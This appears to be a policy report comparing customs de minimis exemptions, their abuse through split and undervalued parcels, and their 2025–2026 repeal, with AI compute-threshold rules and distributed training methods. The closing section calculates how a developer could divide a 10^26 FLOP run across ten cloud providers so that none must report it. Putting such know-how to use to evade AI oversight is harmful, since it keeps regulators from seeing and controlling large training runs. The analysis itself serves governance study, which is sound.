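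By 2023, express carriers handled 19 percent of exempt parcels, the postal service 8 percent and other carriers by air, land and sea 73 percent. To apply the daily limit, customs had to match a buyer's parcels across all of them. If an express company delivers a $500 coat and another carrier delivers a $500 camera to the same person on the same day, each carrier knows of only one $500 parcel. The cargo lists often did not identify the final recipient properly, so customs could miss the match even with both records.

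Customs data on exempt parcels improved slowly. In 2020, only 29 percent of exempt entries used either Type 86 or a second pilot that collected the names and addresses of senders and recipients. The share rose to 79 percent in 2023, but that still left more than 200 million parcels outside both programmes, and postal parcels could not use Type 86. Until 2024, a Type 86 filer could submit the data up to 15 days after the goods arrived, by which time they might already have been delivered to the buyer.

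U.S. Customs and Border Protection planned to start enforcing the daily limit automatically on 28 September 2024, two days before the end of a fiscal year with 1.36 billion exempt parcels. Its system would have rejected a shipment once the recipient's total for the day passed $800. After feedback from the trade, the agency postponed this and planned to first alert filers, from 11 January 2025, when a shipment might exceed the limit. Automatic rejection was to follow at least 30 days later, on 10 February at the earliest.

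Even on that schedule, automatic rejection could have applied to Chinese goods for less than three months, because the government suspended the exemption for them on 2 May. It would also have missed orders that a seller spread over several days.

Fajgelbaum and Khandelwal found evidence that sellers kept parcels just below the $800 limit. An unusually large number of parcels were valued just under it, and 24 percent fewer than expected were valued just above it. Splitting could produce this pattern, but so could lower prices or false declarations. To test for splitting, they looked at single-item shipments, among other checks. A parcel containing one $790 coat is worth $790 however the seller divided the rest of the order. They concluded that splitting did not account for the pattern.

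Splitting was easier under the EU's limit, which applied to each consignment. In 2022 the Wise Persons Group, an advisory panel on customs reform, concluded that the exemption encouraged exporters to break consignments into smaller packages. That conclusion does not show how many of the 2.3 billion shipments in 2023 came from split orders.

### Undervaluation

Undervaluation is simpler than splitting because a seller only has to write a false invoice. Customs can catch it by opening the parcel or by finding the real price in another record.

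The incentive to under-declare a parcel's value depends on how close the goods are to the limit. A US seller saved no duty by declaring a $54 parcel at $20, because it was already exempt. The EU limit was €150, so sellers had a reason to under-declare many more ordinary purchases. To avoid duty on a €200 jacket, a seller had to falsify the invoice in the EU but not in the United States.

The Wise Persons Group, whose 12 members had interviewed public and private organisations, found that declarations for small consignments were "frequently incomplete or inaccurate, often intentionally", and that many declared values fell below the €150 limit. This is good evidence that people who deal with the parcels thought the problem was common, but it does not show what share of parcels had false values. The many values below the limit are weak evidence of false declarations, because most goods that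 people order online are cheap.

In its announcement of the new duty on small parcels, the European Commission (2026) likewise describes many parcels as undervalued, falsely declared or unsafe, but gives no figure. A firm estimate would require officers to open a random sample of parcels and compare the contents with the invoices. Inspections that target suspicious parcels find a higher rate of fraud than exists among all parcels.

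Specialists at U.S. Customs and Border Protection estimated that Type 86 entries involved 34.8 million violations in fiscal 2024, based on a compliance analysis the agency carried out that year. Goods were often undervalued, wrongly classified or in breach of another agency's rules. The agency did not break down the total by type of violation or explain how it had sampled the parcels. It also believes that many parcels entering on cargo lists were undervalued or did not qualify for the exemption, but it gives no total.

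Express carriers' records may be more accurate than most. Fajgelbaum and Khandelwal point out that these companies inspect parcels because they fear audits, and that insurance above $100 depends on the declared value. A seller who declares a $900 camera at $790 cannot insure it for its full price. These are reasons to expect less undervaluation, but false values may still explain part of the cluster just under $800. The same reasons apply less well to the other carriers, which handled most of the parcels.

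### How much of the growth needed no rule-breaking

United States customs recorded 475 million Type 86 entries by the middle of fiscal 2024. If each of the year's estimated 34.8 million violations had involved a different one of those parcels, about 7 percent of them would have had a violation. The full-year rate must have been lower, because the number of entries was higher.

If 7 percent of all 1.36 billion exempt parcels involved a violation, the total would be about 100 million. The number of exempt parcels had risen by 1.22 billion since 2015, so those with violations would account for less than a tenth of the growth. The rate was probably higher among parcels outside Type 86, which customs knew less about, and the agency may have missed some violations. Even at three times that rate, about three-quarters of the growth would have involved no violation.

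Some of the violations also had nothing to do with the limit. A $15 shirt sent under the wrong tariff code would have been exempt under the right one too. Most of the US growth therefore seems not to have depended on false values or split orders. In the EU, the lower limit gave sellers more reason to cheat, so the lawful share may have been smaller.

### The costs of exempting so many parcels

The easiest cost to estimate is lost duty. Using 2023 values, American Action Forum applied a tariff of 15 percent to parcels from China and 2.1 percent to the rest:

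$33.8 billion × 0.15 + $20.7 billion × 0.021 ≈ $5.5 billion

The $5.5 billion is about 36 times the $153 million that the Congressional Budget Office had expected the higher limit to cost over a decade. The earlier figure covered only the increase to $800 and came before the tariffs on China, but the gap still shows how much an exemption's cost can change after lawmakers have agreed to it. The $5.5 billion is also based on the assumption that shoppers would have bought the same goods after paying duty, so the government would probably have collected less.

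U.S. Customs and Border Protection argues that the original reason for the exemption no longer holds. Electronic filing has made duty cheap to collect, while officers still have to screen exempt parcels for illegal goods even though the parcels bring in no revenue. The argument is persuasive for the agency's own budget. The average $54 parcel from China would owe about $8 in duty at 15.3 percent, and an automated system can presumably collect that for less. Defenders of the exemption also count the cost to carriers and buyers, which could easily exceed $8.

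Retailers who import in bulk complained about paying duty on goods that a foreign competitor could send to the same customer duty-free. The difference was largest for clothing. According to the Congressional Research Service, the average US duty on knitted clothing was about 18 percent in 2023, not counting the extra tariffs on China, and seven of the ten product groups with the highest average duties were textiles or clothing. The European Commission makes the same complaint on behalf of companies that manufacture or sell in the EU.

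Customs officials worry at least as much about what is inside the parcels. They look for counterfeits, unsafe products, weapons, drugs and goods made with forced labour, but a cargo list may describe a parcel too vaguely to help them find these. One customs employee told the Congressional Research Service that "de minimis brought us back to the 1990s in terms of enforcement". The Wise Persons Group considered it very likely that small consignments would contain dangerous or non-compliant goods, and found that customs could not even check every parcel it had identified as risky.

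American Action Forum considers the drug argument for ending the exemption weak. It notes that 99 percent of the fentanyl that US officers seize is found at the southwestern border, and that drugs made up only 21 percent of seizures from exempt parcels in 2021. But what officers find depends on where they search. Several million parcels arrive each day with little data about them, so a low number of seizures could mean that few parcels contained fentanyl or that officers missed those that did. Still, the figures suggest that ending the exemption would not affect the main known route.

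The same problem affects the think tank's argument about counterfeits. The think tank divides the value of counterfeits seized from mail and express parcels by the value of all exempt parcels and gets less than 3 percent. It then treats the rest as legitimate trade that would suffer if the exemption ended, although some of it must have been counterfeits that nobody caught.

### The consumer defence

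The exemption made imported goods cheaper, and its defenders argue that poorer households gained the most. In 2019, 130 members of the House of Representatives signed a letter opposing any cut to the $800 limit. The best evidence for the consumer benefits comes from a study by Fajgelbaum and Khandelwal. The *Quarterly Journal of Economics* has asked them to revise and resubmit it, according to Khandelwal's website.

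Official trade statistics leave out exempt parcels, so the two economists obtained confidential records from three express carriers. The records covered about 350 million exempt shipments between 2014 and 2022 and included each parcel's declared value, origin and destination. The economists matched postal codes with census data to compare spending in richer and poorer areas. They also obtained a customs sample of 4.5 million low-value shipments from all carriers, covering the first week of December in several years.

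In the poorest areas, exempt parcels accounted for 73 percent of spending on goods shipped directly from abroad, compared with 52 percent in the richest. Chinese goods, on which the exemption saved more duty, made up 48 percent of exempt purchases in the poorest areas and 22 percent in the richest.

The exemption therefore made average tariffs on directly shipped goods lower in the poorest areas than in the richest, instead of higher. The rates were 0.5 percent in the poorest areas and 1.5 percent in the richest. Without the exemption, the same purchases would have faced average tariffs of 11.8 percent and 6.5 percent.

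To estimate the total loss from ending the exemption, the economists also needed to know how sellers and buyers respond to prices. They used the cluster of parcels just under $800. In their model, a seller that pays no duty sets its price according to its unit cost and the price sensitivity of its customers:

price = unit cost × σ / (σ − 1)

Here σ is roughly the percentage by which a seller's sales fall when its price rises by 1 percent. The study estimates σ at 4.42 for shipments from China. A seller whose product costs $650 to make and ship would ideally charge $840. At that price, a 15.3 percent tariff would add $129 in costs and customs paperwork about $23. The seller earns more by cutting the price to $800, which avoids both. The buyer saves $40, and the parcel adds to the cluster at the limit.

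The size of the cluster helps economists estimate σ. If buyers switch easily between sellers, σ is high and profit margins are thin, so few sellers can afford to cut their prices to $800. A larger cluster therefore suggests a lower σ. To separate the effect of the US limit from ordinary pricing habits, the economists compared US-bound parcels before and after March 2016. They also compared these parcels with ones that passed through the United States on their way to other rich countries and were not subject to US duty.

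They then calculated what would happen if the tariff and a paperwork cost of $23.19 applied to every parcel. The main estimate is a loss of $10.9 billion a year, after counting the new tariff revenue as money returned to consumers. The estimate from the customs sample is $13.0 billion. The annual loss per person is $44 in areas with a median household income below $40,000, $36 in areas around $100,000 and $89 in the richest areas. As a share of income, however, the loss is larger in the poorest areas than in the richest.

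The paperwork cost affects these results more than the tariffs do. The $23.19 cost consists of an average broker's charge of $20.97 and a government fee of $2.22. For a $54 parcel, the total is 43 percent of the value, nearly three times the tariff rate on Chinese goods. American Action Forum estimates that ending the exemption would cost $8 billion to $30 billion a year, and almost all of that range comes from different assumptions about fees. The estimate takes its tariff rates and some of its fees from the same study, so it does not independently support these results.

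If brokers find a cheap way to process small parcels, or if sellers go back to importing in bulk, consumers lose much less than these estimates suggest. A bulk importer can cover a whole container with one declaration, so the paperwork adds very little to the price of each shirt.

The economists' carrier and customs samples were both imperfect. The three express carriers handled more expensive parcels than the rest of the industry, and fewer of their parcels came from China. The customs sample covered all carriers, but only for a week in the Christmas shopping season. Estimates from both samples put the loss above $10 billion, which makes the result more credible, although they share an assumption about fees.

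The study also measures only part of what the exemption did. Its model has no American competitors, so it cannot count the sales that domestic shops and factories would regain without the exemption. It does not estimate the value of keeping out dangerous goods either. The $10.9 billion is an estimate of what consumers would lose, which has to be weighed against those benefits. It is good evidence that the exemption helped ordinary shoppers and that people wanted much of the trade that overwhelmed customs.

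## How the United States and the European Union replaced their exemptions

Most of the parcels that overwhelmed customs were probably lawful, so catching more fraud would not have stopped them. The United States ended its exemption and has charged duty on low-value parcels from every country since August 2025. The EU ended its exemption in July 2026 and now charges a flat €3 per item, which it plans to replace with ordinary duties in 2028.

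### The American exemption ended in stages

| Date | Change | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2 May 2025 | Exemption ends for goods from China and Hong Kong | Presidential order under emergency powers |
| 29 August 2025 | Exemption ends for all countries | Presidential order under emergency powers |
| 24 June 2026 | Customs suspends the exemption indefinitely | Agency rules under section 1321, which authorises the exemption |
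| 1 July 2027 | Repeal takes effect | Act of Congress, signed 4 July 2025 |

President Trump used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets a president restrict dealings in foreign property after declaring a national emergency, to end the US exemption. In February 2025 he ordered an end to the exemption for goods from Canada, Mexico and China, but soon put this on hold. An April order ended the exemption for goods from China and Hong Kong, and a July order extended this to every country.

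Between those two orders, Congress voted to repeal the exemption effective July 2027. That would have given businesses two years to adjust, but the president's July order gave them 30 days. The House Budget Committee had written that the 2027 date did not limit what the president could do before then.

On 20 February 2026, the Supreme Court ruled in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that IEEPA does not let a president impose tariffs, which made the emergency powers a less certain basis for suspending the parcel exemption. The Court did not consider the exemption. Trump ended the IEEPA tariffs the same day and signed a separate order that kept the exemption suspended.

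In June, U.S. Customs and Border Protection issued new rules that suspend the whole $800 exemption, using its existing power to make exceptions under section 1321. The rules give the suspension a second legal basis, so it would continue even if the president withdrew his order. The separate exemptions for gifts and travellers' goods remain in force.

### The court challenge

Detroit Axle, a family-run car parts distributor, had built its business partly on shipping duty-free parcels to American customers. It sued over the suspension in May 2025 and lost on 13 August 2026. The ruling was unanimous, according to Axios' *Trump wins legal battle to keep cheap imports subject to tariffs* (2026).

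The case depended on the meaning of "privilege". IEEPA lets a president "nullify" or "void" the exercise of any privilege that involves foreign property, and section 1321 calls duty-free entry a privilege. Detroit Axle argued that the word covered only traditional property rights, such as an owner's right to resist seizure. In *Axle of Dearborn, Inc. v. Dep't of Com* (2026), a three-judge panel of the U.S. Court of International Trade found no such limit in the text.

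The company also argued that ending a tariff exemption is the same as imposing a tariff, which the Supreme Court had just forbidden. The two cost an importer the same, but the judges considered who had set the rate. Without the exemption, a $50 parcel owes the duties that Congress imposed or authorised for more expensive shipments of the same goods, so the president had not created a new tariff.

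The court did not decide a separate claim about the IEEPA tariffs (KPMG, 2026). A successful appeal on the exemption might entitle Detroit Axle to refunds but would be unlikely to bring duty-free parcels back for long, because the agency's own rules would still apply and the repeal takes effect in July 2027.

### Fewer parcels and more duty

By 17 December 2025, the United States had collected more than $1 billion in duty on over 246 million low-value shipments, according to Supply Chain Dive. That is about $4 per shipment.

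The number of parcels appears to have fallen sharply. For the first 119 days after 2 May 2025, only goods from China and Hong Kong lost the exemption, and for the next 111 days all countries' goods did. If China's share was still 62 percent, as in 2021, the fiscal 2024 pace of about 3.7 million parcels a day would have brought in:

3.7 million × (0.62 × 119 + 111) ≈ 680 million parcels

The actual number was a little over a third of that. The estimate is rough because China's share may have changed. If sellers switched to bulk shipping, the volume of goods fell less than the number of parcels.

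Revenue in those first months came in at a pace of about $1.6 billion a year, well below the American Action Forum's estimate of $5.5 billion, although a full year with all countries included would bring in more. In *$1 billion in de minimis tariff revenue has been collected*, Buchwald interprets the customs data as a sign that Americans cut their purchases. The government may have to refund some of the revenue because it included IEEPA tariffs that the Supreme Court later ruled unlawful.

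Customs also reported an 82 percent rise in seizures of unsafe or illegal low-value goods after the exemption ended for China. The agency plausibly credits better data, but officers may also have searched more parcels, and the figure cannot show whether smuggling rose or fell.

The postal figures are easier to compare. According to U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Indefinite Suspension of the De Minimis Exemption for Mail Shipments* (2026), 74.8 million exempt parcels came by mail in fiscal 2024. From September to November 2025, after the exemption had ended for all countries, 7.25 million postal parcels arrived. At that rate, about 29 million would arrive in a year, 61 percent fewer than in fiscal 2024.

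Postal traffic had already been shrinking by about 12 percent a year since 2021, so not all of the fall was due to the new policy. If that trend had continued for another year, there would still have been about 66 million parcels. The agency expects no recovery and projects 25.7 million postal parcels for 2026 and 7.5 million for 2036.

### A cheaper route through the mail

Ending the exemption created a new difference in duties between mailed and couriered parcels. By early 2026, mailed parcels were subject only to a general 10 percent surcharge under the temporary postal system, while couriered parcels were also subject to every other duty that applied to the goods.

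Customs estimated from a sample of 392,312 courier and other non-postal entries that these other duties averaged 8.62 percent of the goods' value. On $100 worth of typical goods, the importer would have paid $10 by mail and $18.62 by courier. Importers could use the mail to avoid tariffs that the government had imposed for national security or in response to unfair trade. Postal officials could not simply charge the missing duties, because senders did not have to supply the tariff codes that determine the rates.

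A new postal process closed most of this gap on 24 July 2026. Whoever files the entry must now supply a full tariff code and pay all applicable duties. Customs expected this to raise an extra $316 million a year at late-2025 volumes, and less as postal traffic declines.

### The EU's flat duty

The Council of the EU, where national ministers vote on laws, ended the European exemption with *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/382*. The ministers adopted it on 11 February 2026, and it took effect on 1 July. According to the European Outdoor Group, a trade association, the Council said sellers had increasingly abused the exemption by undervaluing goods and splitting consignments.

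The Council of the EU chose to charge a single amount, regardless of origin, because it concluded that existing computer systems could not yet calculate ordinary duties for every low-value item. Ordinary rates vary with the type of goods and often with their origin, and almost 5.9 billion low-value items entered the EU in 2025, or about 16 million a day.

In a consignment worth up to €150, goods with the same tariff classification generally share one €3 charge. The first two rows of this table are the European Commission's examples, and the third applies the same rule to a parcel with goods under three tariff headings.

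| Parcel | Number of items | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| Five T-shirts | 1 | €3 |
| Three T-shirts and a watch | 2 | €6 |
| A T-shirt, a watch and a toy | 3 | €9 |

The EU plans to replace the flat €3 duty with ordinary duties on 1 July 2028, when a shared customs data hub that can calculate the duty on each parcel is due to open. If the hub is late, the EU can extend the €3 duty, according to the European Commission.

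### Why splitting a small parcel no longer pays

If a seller sends the T-shirt, watch and toy in three parcels, the duty is €3 on each, so the total is still €9. Sending five T-shirts in five parcels instead of one raises the duty from €3 to €15. The duty on an order with k different items is at least 3 × k euros however the seller divides it, because each item has to be in at least one parcel.

Splitting can still save money on orders worth more than €150, which are subject to ordinary duties. At a rate of 10 percent, the duty on a €300 order of identical T-shirts is €30. If the seller sends it as two €150 consignments and customs accepts them as separate, the duty is €6. Undervaluation also still saves money near the limit. The duty on a €200 jacket is €20 at the same rate, but €3 if the seller declares it at €150.

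Ordinary percentage duties, due in 2028, should remove the gain from splitting, because a 10 percent duty on €300 of goods equals the total duty on two €150 parcels. But they will bring back a reason to undervalue cheaper goods. Declaring a €100 coat at €50 saves nothing under the flat duty but would save €5 at 10 percent. American sellers already face this incentive, because they no longer have an exempt range in which the declared value makes no difference.

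The flat duty also gives sellers a reason to misdescribe goods. If a scarf, a belt and a hat belong under three tariff codes, declaring them under one would cut the duty from €9 to €3. Customs officers therefore need to check a parcel's contents as well as its value.

Relative to price, the flat duty is heaviest on the cheapest goods. It is 150 percent of the price of a €2 phone case and 3 percent of the price of a €100 coat. It is higher than an ordinary 10 percent duty for items worth less than €30 and lower for those worth more.

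Sellers of very cheap goods can avoid most of the charge by importing in bulk. At an ordinary rate of 10 percent, the duty on a container of 10,000 phone cases worth €2 each is €2,000, or 20 cents per case. Sending each case to its buyer in a separate parcel would cost €30,000 in duty. Shoppers can also save by buying several identical items at once, since the duty on five T-shirts in one parcel is only 60 cents each.

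### The first months of the €3 duty

Parcel traffic fell quickly after 1 July 2026, though early estimates differ:

- Euronews' *EU tax* (2026) put the fall in small parcels from China at 30 to 40 percent in late August.
- Parcel volumes in the Netherlands were down 46 percent by 10 September, according to Dirk Gotink, a member of the European Parliament quoted by Pandiello (2026), in *EU sees ‘massive’ drop in Chinese parcel shipments after €3 fee*. Gotink called the effect bigger than expected.
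- The number of low-value parcels entering the EU had halved by mid-September, according to Euronews' *EU halves cheap parcel influx in bid to rein in Chinese e-commerce* (2026).

These figures cover different places and at most about ten weeks. Some sellers may also have sent goods early to avoid the duty, which would make the drop in July look larger. But the reports all point to a large fall. *China-Europe e-commerce cargo after EU de minimis reform* (Chatterjee, 2026) also reports that e-commerce air cargo from China to Europe fell sharply and that airlines cut capacity.

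Chatterjee also found that sellers were changing how they fulfil orders, which makes it harder to tell how much less Europeans bought. If sellers moved stock into European warehouses or put more goods in each parcel, the number of parcels would fall faster than sales.

The duty still raised €224 million in seven weeks at Belgium's main entry point, according to The Irish Times' *EU’s small parcel fee targeting Chinese goods leads to drop in imports* (2026). At €3 each, that is about 75 million items, or 1.5 million a day.

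American sellers seem to have noticed less of a change. Kurian (2026), in *EU €3 duty pushes US e-commerce sellers towards DDP*, found little sign of a sudden drop among merchants who use the shipping company ePost Global. This would make sense if they sell more expensive goods than Chinese platforms do, because €3 adds little to the price of a €100 product. A senior Commission official denied that the change specifically targets China, according to Law360's *Customs Change Isn't Singling Out China, EU Official Says*. The rule treats all countries alike, but a flat charge puts the most pressure on sellers of the cheapest goods.

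### Four remedies and their costs

The United States and the European Union abolished their exemptions, changed the unit they count, moved reporting duties to platforms and carriers, and collected better data. Each of these four remedies has a possible counterpart in AI law.

**Abolishing the exemption.** In January 2025, U.S. Customs and Border Protection first published two milder proposals, one to collect more data on exempt parcels and another to exclude goods subject to certain special tariffs. It later rejected the first because more data would have given officers more work without raising revenue, and the second because a partial exemption would have given sellers a reason to misdescribe goods so that they still qualified.

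Abolition avoids these problems but imposes costs on every buyer, including the law-abiding majority. Fajgelbaum and Khandelwal had estimated the loss to American consumers at $10.9 billion a year, much of it from paperwork. Goods that do not qualify for the simplified postal process generally need two forms. The customs agency estimates that these take an importer about 15 minutes and values that time at $9.15, before any broker's fee. Detroit Axle's lawsuit was the main legal objection, and American Action Forum opposed abolition on behalf of consumers.

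The EU changed the unit of count by charging a duty per item. This duty is simple to calculate and removes most of the gain from splitting, but it takes little account of the goods' value and depends on accurate descriptions of them. The EU accepted these drawbacks temporarily because it did not yet have the systems to charge ordinary duties.

Collecting duty from millions of individual buyers would be slow, so the United States and the EU turned to businesses that handle many parcels. In the EU, the seller or importer normally declares and pays the €3 duty, according to the European Commission's *Guidance and legal text on temporary flat fee on low-value imports* (2026). The Commission stresses that the duty falls on businesses, but they can pass it on by raising prices. Kurian reports that more American merchants now pay the duty up front instead of leaving their European customers to pay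 on delivery.

Much of the customs work for parcels to the United States now takes place in the sender's country. Canada Post's *Sending packages to the U.S* says customers need a 13-character code to prove they have prepaid the duty. Even a gift worth less than $100 needs a code, although it is still exempt from duty.

The new American postal process also limits filing to the owner or buyer of the goods or a licensed customs broker. About half of the companies that had been filing were not brokers. Customs valued filers' extra time at only about $176,000 a year in total, but it could not estimate several costs that may be much larger, including brokers' fees, temporary stops in mail from some countries and lost trade.

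**Collecting better data.** Charging duty does not make a product safe. In targeted EU inspections in 2025, more than 60 percent of the products checked failed to meet EU standards. The rate among all imports is probably lower, because inspectors chose product types, such as toys and cosmetics, where they expected problems. Since 1 November 2026, sellers have had to give customs a product identifier for each item, so that officers who find a dangerous toy can look for others of the same type.

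A new €2 EU handling charge began the same day. ParcelHero, a British parcel company, objected that the charge and the identifiers came on top of the €3 duty as Christmas traffic peaked, according to Post & Parcel's *ParcelHero* (2026).

The United States is also asking for more information. Since 22 October 2026, the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) has required electronic safety certificates for the mailed products it regulates. According to the CPSC, senders could not file these certificates earlier because customs collected no entry data for international mail. A proposal from October would also change what importers must file for goods worth up to $2,500 and require a financial guarantee for some of those goods. The public can comment until 7 December 2026, according to NoticeWatch's *Low-Value Shipments* (2026).

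## Spreading one training run over many sites

The parcels in a split order can travel separately, but sites sharing a training run must regularly exchange results because they are all updating the same model. Splitting the run doesn't reduce the total compute counted under the AI Act, but it can make an unreported run harder to find.

### Why training normally needs chips close together

In each step of training, the chips process a batch of text, calculate how every parameter should change, and update the parameters. To go faster, a developer gives each of several groups of chips a full copy of the model and a different share of the batch. Each group calculates slightly different changes, so the groups exchange their results and average them before the next step. Without this exchange, the copies would become increasingly different, and the developer would end up with several models, each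 trained on only part of the data.

The exchange is large because it includes a number for every parameter. At two bytes per number, a model with 100 billion parameters produces 200 gigabytes (GB) of changes per step. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, put link speeds at hundreds of gigabytes a second inside one server and tens of gigabytes a second between servers in the same data centre. An internet connection of 400 megabits a second would take more than an hour to send 200 GB.

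*Distributed and Decentralised Training* works through a milder case, in which a step takes 4 seconds and an exchange over the internet takes 60. The chips then compute for only a small part of the time:

4 / (4 + 60) = 6.25%

The method is impractical for a very large model. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) considers DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters. At a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits a second, each exchange would take about eight days. Training needed about 235,000 exchanges, so the run would take some 5,000 years.

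Synchronizing the groups also makes a run fragile, because none can start the next step until the slowest has finished the current one. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 chips and recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours.

Moving data eventually limits training inside data centres too. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that, with current technology, a three-month run cannot efficiently exceed 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. That limit is 200 times California's threshold, so it does little to constrain the models these laws cover today.

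### Many local steps, then one exchange

In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication" training. Each site trains its own full copy of the model on its own share of the data for many steps, up to about 500, before exchanging results with the other sites.

For each parameter, every site subtracts the value it has reached from the value at which the round began. The sites average these differences:

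Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ_start − θ_m)

Here M is the number of sites, θ_start is the shared value at the start of the round and θ_m is the value site m has reached. Suppose a parameter starts at 1.00 and two sites move it to 0.90 and 0.94. The differences are 0.10 and 0.06, which average 0.08, so the simplest version of the method sets the new shared value to 0.92. DiLoCo also carries over some of the movement from earlier rounds. According to *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from Google DeepMind and Google Research, this gives a much better model than plain averaging.

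In the example with 4-second steps, 500 steps take 2,000 seconds, and the sites then lose 60 seconds to the exchange:

2,000 / (2,000 + 60) ≈ 97%

Later methods also shrink each exchange. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that sends only the 64 largest changes in each block of 4,096 and rounds them heavily. Each site saves what it did not send and adds it to later rounds. The method makes each exchange more than 146 times smaller, which cuts 288 GB to about 2 GB for a model with 72 billion parameters stored at four bytes each.

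Agora, a system from the company Pluralis Research, splits a model's layers among participants, each of whom passes results to whoever holds the next layers. This lets people with ordinary consumer chips help train a model too large for any one of their machines.

### The cost in efficiency, memory and reliability

When sites train separately for many steps, their copies of the model diverge, and averaging the copies wastes some of the work. Epoch AI estimates that going from one site to eight has the same effect as dividing the training compute by 1.5. If the pattern continued, a run on 10,000 sites would need about six times the compute of a single-site run to produce an equally good model.

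That estimate comes from a 2025 study of DiLoCo by Charles and colleagues. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* interprets the same study more hopefully, noting that the method worked better as models grew and in some settings beat ordinary training. The two readings are compatible, because the loss can grow with the number of sites and shrink with the size of the model. But nobody has published a test near 10²⁶ FLOP, where both effects would be large.

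Memory also limits training across many sites, because DiLoCo requires each site to store the whole model along with extra records for training it. Covenant-72B's participants each needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips. A developer whose sites have less memory has to choose a smaller model and train it on more text to use the same compute, and the gains from extra text diminish.

Spreading a run can make it more reliable, however. The first version of DiLoCo still waited for the slowest site at each exchange. Google's newer version merges the results of whichever groups have reported, so a broken chip holds up only its own group. Google simulated this for clusters in which each chip fails once a year on average:

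| Chips in the simulation | Useful time, one group | Useful time, 16 groups |
|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 88% | 99% |
| 600,000 | 69% | 96% |
| 2.4 million | 40% | 86% |

With 150,000 chips, one fails about every three and a half minutes. The researchers used only thousands of chips and simulated the rest, but the results still give a large company a reason to divide a run into loosely connected groups of chips, whether or not the groups are far apart.

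### From INTELLECT-1 to Covenant-72B

The startup Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 in 2024. *INTELLECT-1 Release*, the company's announcement, describes the model as the first with 10 billion parameters to be trained jointly by contributors around the world. At its peak, the run used 14 groups of eight chips. The groups worked separately for about 38 minutes and then spent about eight minutes exchanging results, so they were computing 82 percent of the time.

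Covenant-72B, reported by Lidin and colleagues in March 2026, is about seven times larger. Its participants trained for 20 minutes at a time and spent 70 seconds on each exchange, which raised the share of time spent computing to 94.5 percent. At most 20 of them contributed to any one round, and at least 70 took part over the whole run. The model scored 67.1 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Meta's Llama 2 70B, released in 2023, scored 65.6 after ordinary training on nearly twice as much text. Low-communication training can therefore produce a sound model of this size, but this one was years behind the best.

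In July 2026, Avraham and colleagues reported a training run that anyone could join and that used mostly consumer chips. Over 40 days, 330 machines took part, with 669 arrivals and 607 departures. The system processed 63 percent as much text per unit of computing power as a conventional cluster.

| Run over the internet | Reported | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of the EU threshold |
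|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | 0.6% |
| Consilience 40B | 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | 3% |
| Covenant-72B | 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 5% |
| Pluralis-8B | 2026 | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 2.6 × 10²² | 0.3% |

For comparison, Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) describes an open research run on compute donated by a foundation. The model uses 23 billion of its parameters on each token and was due to train on 18 trillion tokens by 1 December. The full run would take about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, five times the compute of Covenant-72B and a quarter of the EU threshold.

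At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest completed training runs over the internet had used about a thousandth of the compute of the largest models of the time. Compute had been growing about twentyfold a year for internet runs and fivefold for the largest models. At those rates, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubted that volunteers and small companies could find enough chips to sustain that growth. It expected no internet run to catch up this decade.

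But a training run over the internet can cross a fixed legal threshold without reaching the frontier. Covenant-72B would have needed about 21 times as much compute to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, which is roughly one more year of twentyfold growth. Epoch AI also considers Folding@home, a project that used volunteers' computers to simulate proteins. A network running at the project's peak speed of 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations a second could perform about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days. This is only a rough guide, because simulating proteins is very different from training a language model.

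The teams behind these runs openly publish their progress and describe their methods in detail. If one of these runs crosses the EU threshold, the difficulty will be deciding who has to report it. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* uses "decentralised" only for runs that pool contributors' machines with nobody in charge. No project has yet removed every central coordinator, but some aim to. If they succeed, there might be no company to report the run and nobody able to switch the model off.

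### Companies that spread their runs openly

Large AI companies have a different reason to use several sites. The biggest training runs already draw more than 100 megawatts, about as much as 80,000 households, and forecasts for 2030 reach 5 gigawatts or more. It can be easier to find that much electricity in several places than in one. OpenAI has said that it trained GPT-4.5 in more than one data centre, and Google has said the same of Gemini 1.5.

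Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sketches a 10-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, connected by dedicated fibre-optic cables. These cables are much faster than an ordinary internet connection and avoid most of the losses in the experiments above. Epoch AI expects companies to build single sites of several gigawatts first.

None of this is evidence of avoidance. One company owns or rents all the sites and knows the total compute. Regulators can also find the sites from satellite images, because they are huge buildings with their own power supply. The number of companies using distributed training is therefore a poor measure of how many are trying to escape the law.

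### A run of 10²⁶ operations at ten cloud companies

Suppose a developer does want to divide a run so that no cloud company sees all of it. The run needs 10²⁶ FLOP, and each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40 percent of the top speed of Nvidia's H100. In 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, one chip performs:

4 × 10¹⁴ × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.1 × 10²¹ operations

The developer needs about 32,000 chips:

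10²⁶ / (3.1 × 10²¹) ≈ 32,000

If ten cloud companies share the work equally, each hosts about 3,200 chips and performs 10²⁵ FLOP. Under a rule requiring cloud companies to report only customers who used more than 10²⁶ FLOP, none of the ten would have to report.

But the customer would still be very conspicuous to each company. A block of 3,200 chips is a fifth of the cluster that trained Llama 3.1 405B, and 20 times as many chips as all the participants in a typical round of Covenant-72B together had to supply. Over 90 days, each company would provide about 7 million chip-hours.

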